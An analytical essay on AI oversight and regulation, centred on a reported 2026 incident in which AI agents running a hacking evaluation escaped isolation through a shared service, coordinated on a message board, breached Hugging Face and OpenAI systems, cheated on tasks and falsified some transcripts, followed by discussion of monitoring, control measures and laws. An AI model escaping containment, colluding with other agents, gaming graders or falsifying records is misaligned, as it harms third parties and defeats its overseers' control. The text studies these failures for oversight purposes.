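Observation after release works best for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. The flattering update was all of these except that OpenAI couldn't undo any bad decisions people had already made on its advice. Rare harms are much harder to detect, even with a proper comparison. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting that an update has raised the rate of some harm from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% level of significance. It needs roughly this many users in each group:

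*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

An A/B test needs about 1,500 users per group to detect a rise in complaints from 5% to 7.5% of users. Detecting a rise in a severe harm from 1 to 1.5 per 100,000 users, which is also a 50% increase, takes about 7.8 million users per group, so a small test would almost certainly miss that increase.

A company as large as OpenAI could find 7.8 million users, but it would also need to know what happened to them after they closed the app. Few companies can detect a suicide attempt, a lost job or a damaged marriage from chat logs. They could survey volunteers over several months, though the people in most trouble might be the first to stop answering.

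The prevalence figures also don't measure the chatbot's effect on users. The estimated 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal intent may have already been in distress and wanted someone to talk to. The chatbot may have helped some of them and harmed others. OpenAI can't separate these effects without a comparison group. It could create one by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first, but then it would knowingly leave the others without it for a while.

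### Who bears the cost of the experiment

Iterative deployment makes the public part of an experiment. In a drug trial, participants normally give consent and an ethics committee reviews the plan. OpenAI didn't tell the users of its April update that anything important had changed, and some of the people most at risk, such as teenagers and people with delusions, are the least able to judge that risk. The company earns money from the product while users and their families bear much of the harm. Some have gone to court. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several American states have subpoenaed the company over user safety.

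OpenAI says that developers can't predict every problem from theory or laboratory tests. Its experience with GPT-3 supports this, since it prepared for propaganda and then had to deal with medical spam. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it also argues that gradual releases give society time to adapt. Delaying a release also keeps the models from people they would help, including some with nobody else to talk to.

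The reply justifies exposing some people to a new model, but not necessarily hundreds of millions within two days. It also doesn't fit the April update well, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and its own testers had noticed something wrong. A slower rollout to people who had agreed to try the new version might have revealed the problem while exposing far fewer users.

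OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and suggests limiting them to trusted users or controlled settings. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which limited use by OpenAI's own staff revealed failures in a long-running model that tests had missed. The company then paused access and added new monitoring. But employees' use of a model at work is a poor guide to how it will affect other users, such as a lonely teenager at home. Keeping a model inside the company also doesn't always protect outsiders, as Hugging Face found that same month.

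## Investigations of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face while taking one of OpenAI's safety tests. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.) OpenAI had procedures for isolating such tests, staff who responded to security alerts and a framework for deciding when a model needed stricter safeguards, so the incident is evidence about these practices as well as the models.

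### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a specific software weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

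With the filters off, OpenAI relied on isolation. OpenAI's first account of the incident (2026), published on 21 July, called the test environment "highly isolated". Agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each one to work alone. But they could all install software through a shared service inside the company, and that service could reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to get online. They also used it to leave notes for one another.

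The test measured how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was containing the models with software that also had weaknesses, so the barrier was less reliable for models that did better on the test.

OpenAI already had monitors, which are models that check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The need to measure maximum ability doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not lower a model's score the way a filter that blocks requests would.

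The tasks made things worse because they included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longest were more likely to join in.

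### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) lists several signs that staff saw before they understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
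| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the shared service | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in on 20 July |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, and worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible. It did not know which model was behind the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By the time Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, the agents had run code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root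 cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI made the connection only because agents had gone on to attack OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. A different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next major release, Astra, took part in the break-in using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI has said several times that Astra itself was not involved in the earlier Hugging Face attack, and that appears to be accurate.

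The decision on 27 June is probably the most revealing. The responders had found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Yet eight days later, the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board. This looks like what Vaughan called structural secrecy, since the people who had seen the odd behaviour did not decide whether to restart the tests. Staff then repaired the service as if the problem were an ordinary security fault. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the tests resuming.

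### Two investigations with different access

Fortune published *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) three days after OpenAI's first account. OpenAI promised a technical report, which it published on 26 August. On the same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

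| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | April to July | 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence | Its own security logs and millions of records of models at work | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Origins of the behaviour in training | Examined | Outside the agreed scope |
| Quality of the safeguards and the response | Examined | Outside the agreed scope |
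| Control over publication | Full | OpenAI could remove non-public details |

Both investigations found that agents had cooperated without permission and had carried on after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Some agents refused. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation, although the other had no authority to give it.

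The reports differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI mostly describes an attempt to find and copy solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents knew how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about the test and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI also describes this mistake, so the reports differ partly in emphasis, but the difference affects the remedy because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

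The two accounts also differ on concealment. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale and apparently as experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive, and that agents were trying to fool automated graders and rarely human reviewers. Both statements may be true if they concern different records, but readers can't check whether they do. Monitoring depends on accurate records, so an outside team should probably resolve this.

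The outside investigators disclosed several limitations. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of credits that OpenAI gave them to run its models. They could not question the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, they had considered whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

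A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The complaint is fair because the scope excluded the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, so only OpenAI has examined its own response. However, the investigators had unusually good access to what the agents wrote, and they declared that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions without their saying so. OpenAI also published facts that reflect badly on it.

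### July and August: first limits and a training pause

OpenAI made its first changes within days of learning what its agents had done. It blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied these research workloads any outbound network access. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, according to its technical report. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company suspended research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could safely resume.

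On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. This second problem led OpenAI to set further limits, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

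This is a fairly good example of an if-then commitment working. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, and the company acted before it was sure a model had reached that level. But that rule probably didn't cover the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, where the framework requires safeguards before release. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol and never intended to release it.

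On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but eight days later it described many of the same measures as responses to the Hugging Face incident. Both events probably contributed, so it is hard to tell whether either would have been enough alone.

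In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI also says that its new monitoring uses lightweight detectors to check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated reviewers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, an agent can continue for an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the attack took days, but it may be too slow for a faster model.

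The extra computation averages roughly 20% but varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. It also requires monitoring when Astra uses tools for any other purpose.

False alarms could be another drawback. If a company ran 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, staff would have 100 false alarms to clear, which would take 50 hours at half an hour each. People who clear many false alarms may be less careful with later ones. In June, staff let the run continue after a real alert.

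### The framework that OpenAI promised to rewrite

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explained that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Constantin adds that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which had owned the framework. The company called this streamlining. An internal advisory group still oversees the framework, but removing the team just before the framework needed its largest revision seems poorly timed.

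OpenAI does not seem to have updated its main policy between April 2025 and the end of November 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is newer, but it came out in May, before the incident, and explains how the company meets specific legal requirements. OpenAI has therefore changed its practice faster than its main policy. That is better than publishing new rules and carrying on as before. But outsiders can't yet compare the old commitments with the new ones, and OpenAI can more easily drop a requirement that exists only in a blog post.

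### Astra's rating and release

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It planned to release the model soon but give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The large training run had restarted on 28 August.

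OpenAI based this judgement partly on better refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still doesn't refuse all such requests, OpenAI also relies on filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access.

OpenAI also built a test from the July incident by adding tempting targets near the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The test measures whether a model attempts an attack, which a stronger barrier wouldn't change.

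OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, however. If there were 100, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of attempts at about 3%. At that rate, 600 of 20,000 agents on similar tasks would make an attempt, almost as many as attacked Hugging Face. Astra might also have recognised a scenario that resembled a famous incident.

### The second pause and the stages after it

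In September, a configuration error let another model reach the live internet during training. Business Today reports that the new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still in progress. In May, by contrast, training had continued after an internal team noticed agents on the internet.

This time OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this second pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI paused a much wider range of work than in August, less than a month after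 restarting its largest run.

OpenAI called for safety cases that month, asking staff to justify a training run before it starts, whereas a monitor reacts only after something has gone wrong. A safety case for the July tests would have required someone to defend the claim that agents without direct internet access could not get online. A sceptical reviewer could have asked what the shared service was connected to. But the reviewers would still have been OpenAI employees, and they might have accepted the same mistaken assumption as everyone else.

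In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within scope. The decision suggests that the company's tests can stop a release and that good behaviour in one model does not necessarily carry over to the next.

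By November, OpenAI required one review before employees could use a model and another before customers could. The first review covers research models that OpenAI didn't plan to release, which a review before public release would have missed. But the July agents were still at the research stage, before either review. For models at that stage, the company depends on isolation, monitoring and whatever safety case it requires before training.

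### Why a replay proves little

OpenAI also replayed the July agents' recorded activity to test whether its new monitoring would have caught them. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have given staff time to act.

However, OpenAI wrote that it had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Good results on the same incidents are therefore weak evidence that the monitors would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

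Even a fair test on one incident would prove little. Let *d* be the share of such incidents that the monitor catches. The chance of catching one incident is *d*, and the chance of catching two independent ones is *d*². To find the lowest detection rate that is still reasonably compatible with two catches, set this chance to 5%:

*d*² = 0.05

*d* ≈ 0.22

Even if the replay and the September incident both counted as fair tests, the monitor could still miss more than three-quarters of incidents. With the replay alone, the detection rate *d* could be as low as 5%. The true rate may be much higher, but two successes are too few to show that.

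The September alert is better evidence because it flagged a new event in real time. Still, an incident that the monitor misses may never become public, so the known cases will tend to make the monitor look good. The September incident also showed that another safeguard had failed, because a model could still get online after weeks of work on isolation.

A replay also can't test how agents or people would react. Recorded agents can't change their behaviour in response to the monitor, and staff in a replay don't have to decide whether to stop an expensive run. The July agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, which a later model might not do. OpenAI could learn more by asking an outside team to stage unannounced escapes of kinds its monitoring staff haven't seen. It could then publish how many the system caught, how many false alarms it raised and how long people took to respond.

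### Breaches at Anthropic and Meta

Like OpenAI's tests, some of Anthropic's reached real systems. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the evaluations back to April. Axios reports that the announcement followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look, Anthropic's routine checks had missed the breaches for up to three months.

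Meta followed in early August. One of its models had hacked an outside system during a test, and the company blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing firm, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Outside testers are meant to provide an independent check, but they can also add another point where isolation can fail.

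Configuration errors are more ordinary than a chain of unknown software flaws, and a developer can find many of them by checking its setup before each test. But while misconfiguration explains how these models got access to real companies, it doesn't explain why they used that access when they should have stopped.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic stopped the activities that most resembled the ones that had gone wrong. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Neither company's capability thresholds had revealed the problem, because thresholds describe what a model can do and the failures were in how the companies ran their tests.

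### Which weaknesses were foreseeable

Several of the conditions behind the incident were known beforehand, although nobody at OpenAI could have listed the exact flaws its agents would find. A decade earlier, OpenAI had written about models cheating to get rewards, using the example of a boat-racing game in which the model circled to collect points and never finished the race. METR had found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Security engineers routinely assume that any single barrier may fail.

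OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but the report's findings suggest that the behaviour was less so. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. In another case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, so training made similar cheating more likely. Wijk and colleagues note that similar message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

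Much of OpenAI's response deals with access and detection. It removed the shared service from this research environment, added separate layers of isolation and extended monitoring to work that had none. The added isolation and monitoring can help against unfamiliar attacks as well as those that use the known flaws, but none of these changes removes an agent's reasons for attacking. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

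To address those reasons, OpenAI has begun to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It is also expanding its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These changes address the cause more directly, but the evidence so far is mixed. Astra did well on the test that OpenAI modelled on the July incident, but GPT-6.1 Astra then fell short on staying within its authorised scope. Training could also still reward kinds of cheating that the graders miss.

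OpenAI has also set clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. The quick review in September is encouraging, but it concerned an obvious breach at a time when the whole company was watching for danger. The alert of 27 June was ambiguous and came during routine work, and OpenAI has not yet published how its staff handle many alerts like that one.

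## What standards and laws supply so far

After the July incident, OpenAI decided for itself how much isolation and monitoring a dangerous test needs. Standards bodies and governments have begun to write rules for AI developers, and some are now law. Most of these rules require a company to manage its risks but don't set how safe its models must be.

### Standards for managing risk

The American standards agency NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide, in January 2023. NIST divides the work into four functions. "Govern" means writing policies and assigning responsibility, "map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the risks. A team that has never thought about AI risk can learn a lot from the guide. NIST says a company should decide and record how much risk it will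 tolerate, but deliberately leaves the amount to the company, so two companies could follow the whole guide and still release products with very different failure rates.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers similar topics, but a company can pay an outside certifier to check that it conforms. The standard follows a plan-do-check-act cycle. The company plans by assessing its risks and choosing controls, then puts the controls into practice. It checks the results through monitoring, internal audits and reviews by senior managers, then acts by correcting whatever went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company must justify any it leaves out.

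One of those controls requires the company to define and document how it will test an AI system and by what criteria. Suppose two companies sell chatbots with filters against requests for help with weapons. The first decides that its filter may fail in at most 0.1% of attacks, runs 3,000 independent attacks and finds no failures. The second decides that 10% is acceptable, runs 300 attacks and finds 24 failures, or 8%. If both document their criteria and tests, both can satisfy this requirement, although the second filter probably fails dozens of times as often. A certifier might question the 10% limit, because the standard also requires companies to consider the consequences for people and society, but the standard contains no number to compare it with.

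Microsoft's in-house *Responsible AI Standard* is more specific. Its second version, published in June 2022, sets 17 goals for product teams. One goal is that a system should work about equally well for different demographic groups. A team has to identify the groups, set release criteria for performance, test the system against those criteria and justify any target it misses, but it still chooses the numerical targets itself. Microsoft also used the standard to review existing products, and it announced it would retire facial-analysis features that claimed to infer people's emotions. A good process can therefore lead a company to withdraw a product, but this depends on managers' willingness to act on the findings.

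### Whether certification changes practice

ISO/IEC 42001 is only a few years old, so the best evidence about certification comes from older management standards. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching adopters of the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar non-adopters. The adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. This is weak evidence of a safety benefit, although ISO 9001 is mainly about product quality.

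The environmental standard ISO 14001 is a closer comparison, because it requires factories to manage pollution without setting a limit on it. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. It found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after adjusting for past emissions and for the kinds of facility that choose certification. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that the quality of implementation also mattered. Some facilities had the certificate without making the standard part of their daily work, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

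So a process standard can probably improve results without setting a limit. But those factories already had to obey the limits in American clean-air law, and they could measure their emissions and faced a regulator who might act if they didn't reduce them. For catastrophic risks, AI developers usually have neither a number to reduce nor such a regulator. Factories also change more slowly than AI models, so a lesson learned in a factory one year is likely to apply the next. The comparison is more convincing for harms that developers can count, such as biased rankings, than for rare disasters.

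Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The following year, its misconfigured tests gave its models access to three real organisations. This failure doesn't show that certification had no effect, since Anthropic might have made more mistakes without it. But customers should not read the certificate as a finding that the company's tests are safe.

### How Europe's AI standards fell behind

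A formal standard takes time because many parties have to agree on it. ISO estimates about three years from first proposal to publication. In Europe, a working group writes a draft, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on it in a public enquiry, and a revised text normally goes to a final vote. If the standard supports a European law, the European Commission then checks whether it accurately reflects that law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Once a standard passes this check and appears in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

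The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies heavily on these harmonised standards. It puts strict duties on high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, but often states them in general terms. For example, a system must be appropriately accurate, and the standards are meant to help companies determine what that means.

The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed. Its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission describes harmonised standards as "performance-based" and asks for objectively verifiable criteria where such criteria apply. If the two bodies delivered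 standards like these, developers would have some of the measures they lack.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requested the standards by April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays |
| June 2025 | The Commission issued a new request, due on 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC introduced emergency measures and aimed for late 2026 |
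| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The first standard gained legal effect |

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on the committee's work, attributes the delays partly to technical complexity and the need for consensus. Participants came from more than 20 countries and included companies, researchers, consumers and campaign groups, and many experts had never drafted a standard. The presentation gives the second deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the request. The committee was never likely to meet the earlier date, which left only ten weeks for standards that were already late.

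In October 2025, the standards bodies asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to follow a standard before known improvements are made to it. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

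Outsiders have also found the process hard to follow. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to an Ombudsman inquiry document, a complainant had asked about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee. These questions are reasonable because the committee's technical choices can determine what the law requires in practice.

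The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), companies that follow it are presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which sets the quality management requirements. That effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in announcing that the standard "changes everything". The presumption took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide the same presumption.

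EN 18286 is another process standard, since it covers matters such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists the other standards as still in development. These include the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which might give developers a measure or a limit.

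Quality management may have come first partly because it depends less on what models can do. The first standard took about 41 months from request to legal effect. If the length of task that a model can complete doubled every seven months, it would grow over that time by a factor of

2^(41/7) ≈ 58

A record-keeping rule could still be useful after AI models change, but a robustness test designed for the earlier models might be worthless.

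### What the delay did to the law

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, citing the late standards and slow national preparations. Rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

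Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed even if the remaining standards are late again. That gives the committee a reason to finish, but if it doesn't, companies will have to interpret the law themselves.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules. The high-risk duties generally apply to a system already on the market only if the company significantly changes its design after the relevant date, though systems used by public authorities are treated separately. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting those duties. Frequent updates may end the exemption quickly for many AI products, but it still gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid improvements that would count as a significant change.

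### Safety frameworks become a legal duty

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under a different part of the AI Act. The Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them by October 2026. It relies instead on a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not bring a presumption of conformity, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

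Under the Code, much of what companies had been doing voluntarily becomes a way to meet a legal duty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the three and recommends that China adopt a similar duty.

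| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2025, with fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Content of the framework | Measurable risk tiers, including one that no current model has reached, plus safeguards and responsibilities | Tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards that apply above each threshold | Detailed account of tests, safeguards and procedures |
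| Updates | Regular assessment, with each update sent to the EU's AI Office | Yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days | Similar to California's |
| Explanation of changes | Changelog giving how and why the framework changed | Justification for a material modification | Similar to California's |
| Incident reports | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, other periods for other harms | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | 72 hours |

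The Code also requires a developer to estimate when its models might pass the highest risk tier that existing models have reached. This could give authorities time to prepare.

Some of the Code's duties address weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks, such as the lack of a senior risk officer or internal audit. Developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. These duties still needed explaining, and more than a year after the Code was published, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal interpretation and a detailed checklist.

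The duty to explain changes is of limited use because companies' explanations omit many of them. Zhu notes that neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a developer to identify every commitment it has changed, and that SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification". Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Zhu would legally require developers to list their changes, which would be a small burden. Regulators should probably also require them to keep old versions public.

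### What OpenAI wrote to comply

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both the Code and SB 53, and the legal definitions affected what it covers. The framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is far less harm than the Preparedness Framework addresses. It also covers harmful manipulation, about a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main policy.

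The law put manipulation back in OpenAI's documents, but OpenAI has much weaker rules for it than for the other risks. It sets out three tiers of ability for hacking, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than tests before release. That may be right, but without tiers, a model's ability to manipulate people has no threshold that requires action.

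The document is clearer about procedure. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once a year and decide every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It will publish material changes to the framework, with justifications, within 30 days. Two boards oversee those changes, and the company's legal staff decide which ones are necessary. Outsiders can easily check these commitments if they can see the dates.

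OpenAI also wrote that it runs models in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted by default. Two months later, its agents got online through a shared service. The safeguard was real, but readers couldn't tell how hard it would be to get around. A performance standard could have required OpenAI to test that.

### Incident reports and enforcement

SB 53 might not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and nobody was physically injured. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. ExploitGym tested hacking, not escape or deception, so lawyers could disagree about whether it was such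 a test. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better. But a company can't report its own model's involvement before discovering it, and OpenAI didn't discover it until a week after the intrusion ended.

Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

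An early dispute in California concerned the wording of a company's policy. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards that were missing. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

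OpenAI has only been accused, and its interpretation may be correct. But SB 53 holds companies to their frameworks while letting them decide most of what those frameworks contain. This makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A developer that promises to stop at a stated test result could face a penalty for continuing past it, while one that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" could do almost anything. Minimum requirements for the content would reduce this problem, but regulators would need to know what to require.

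### Whether to set standards now

Regulators who set a standard too early may make a poor test mandatory. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk-management framework that, according to Zhang and colleagues, recommends the WMDP and LAB-Bench tests for biological risks. Epoch AI considers both much less informative than a test of practical know-how. If the law required them, developers would have to keep running them and might treat the results as sufficient.

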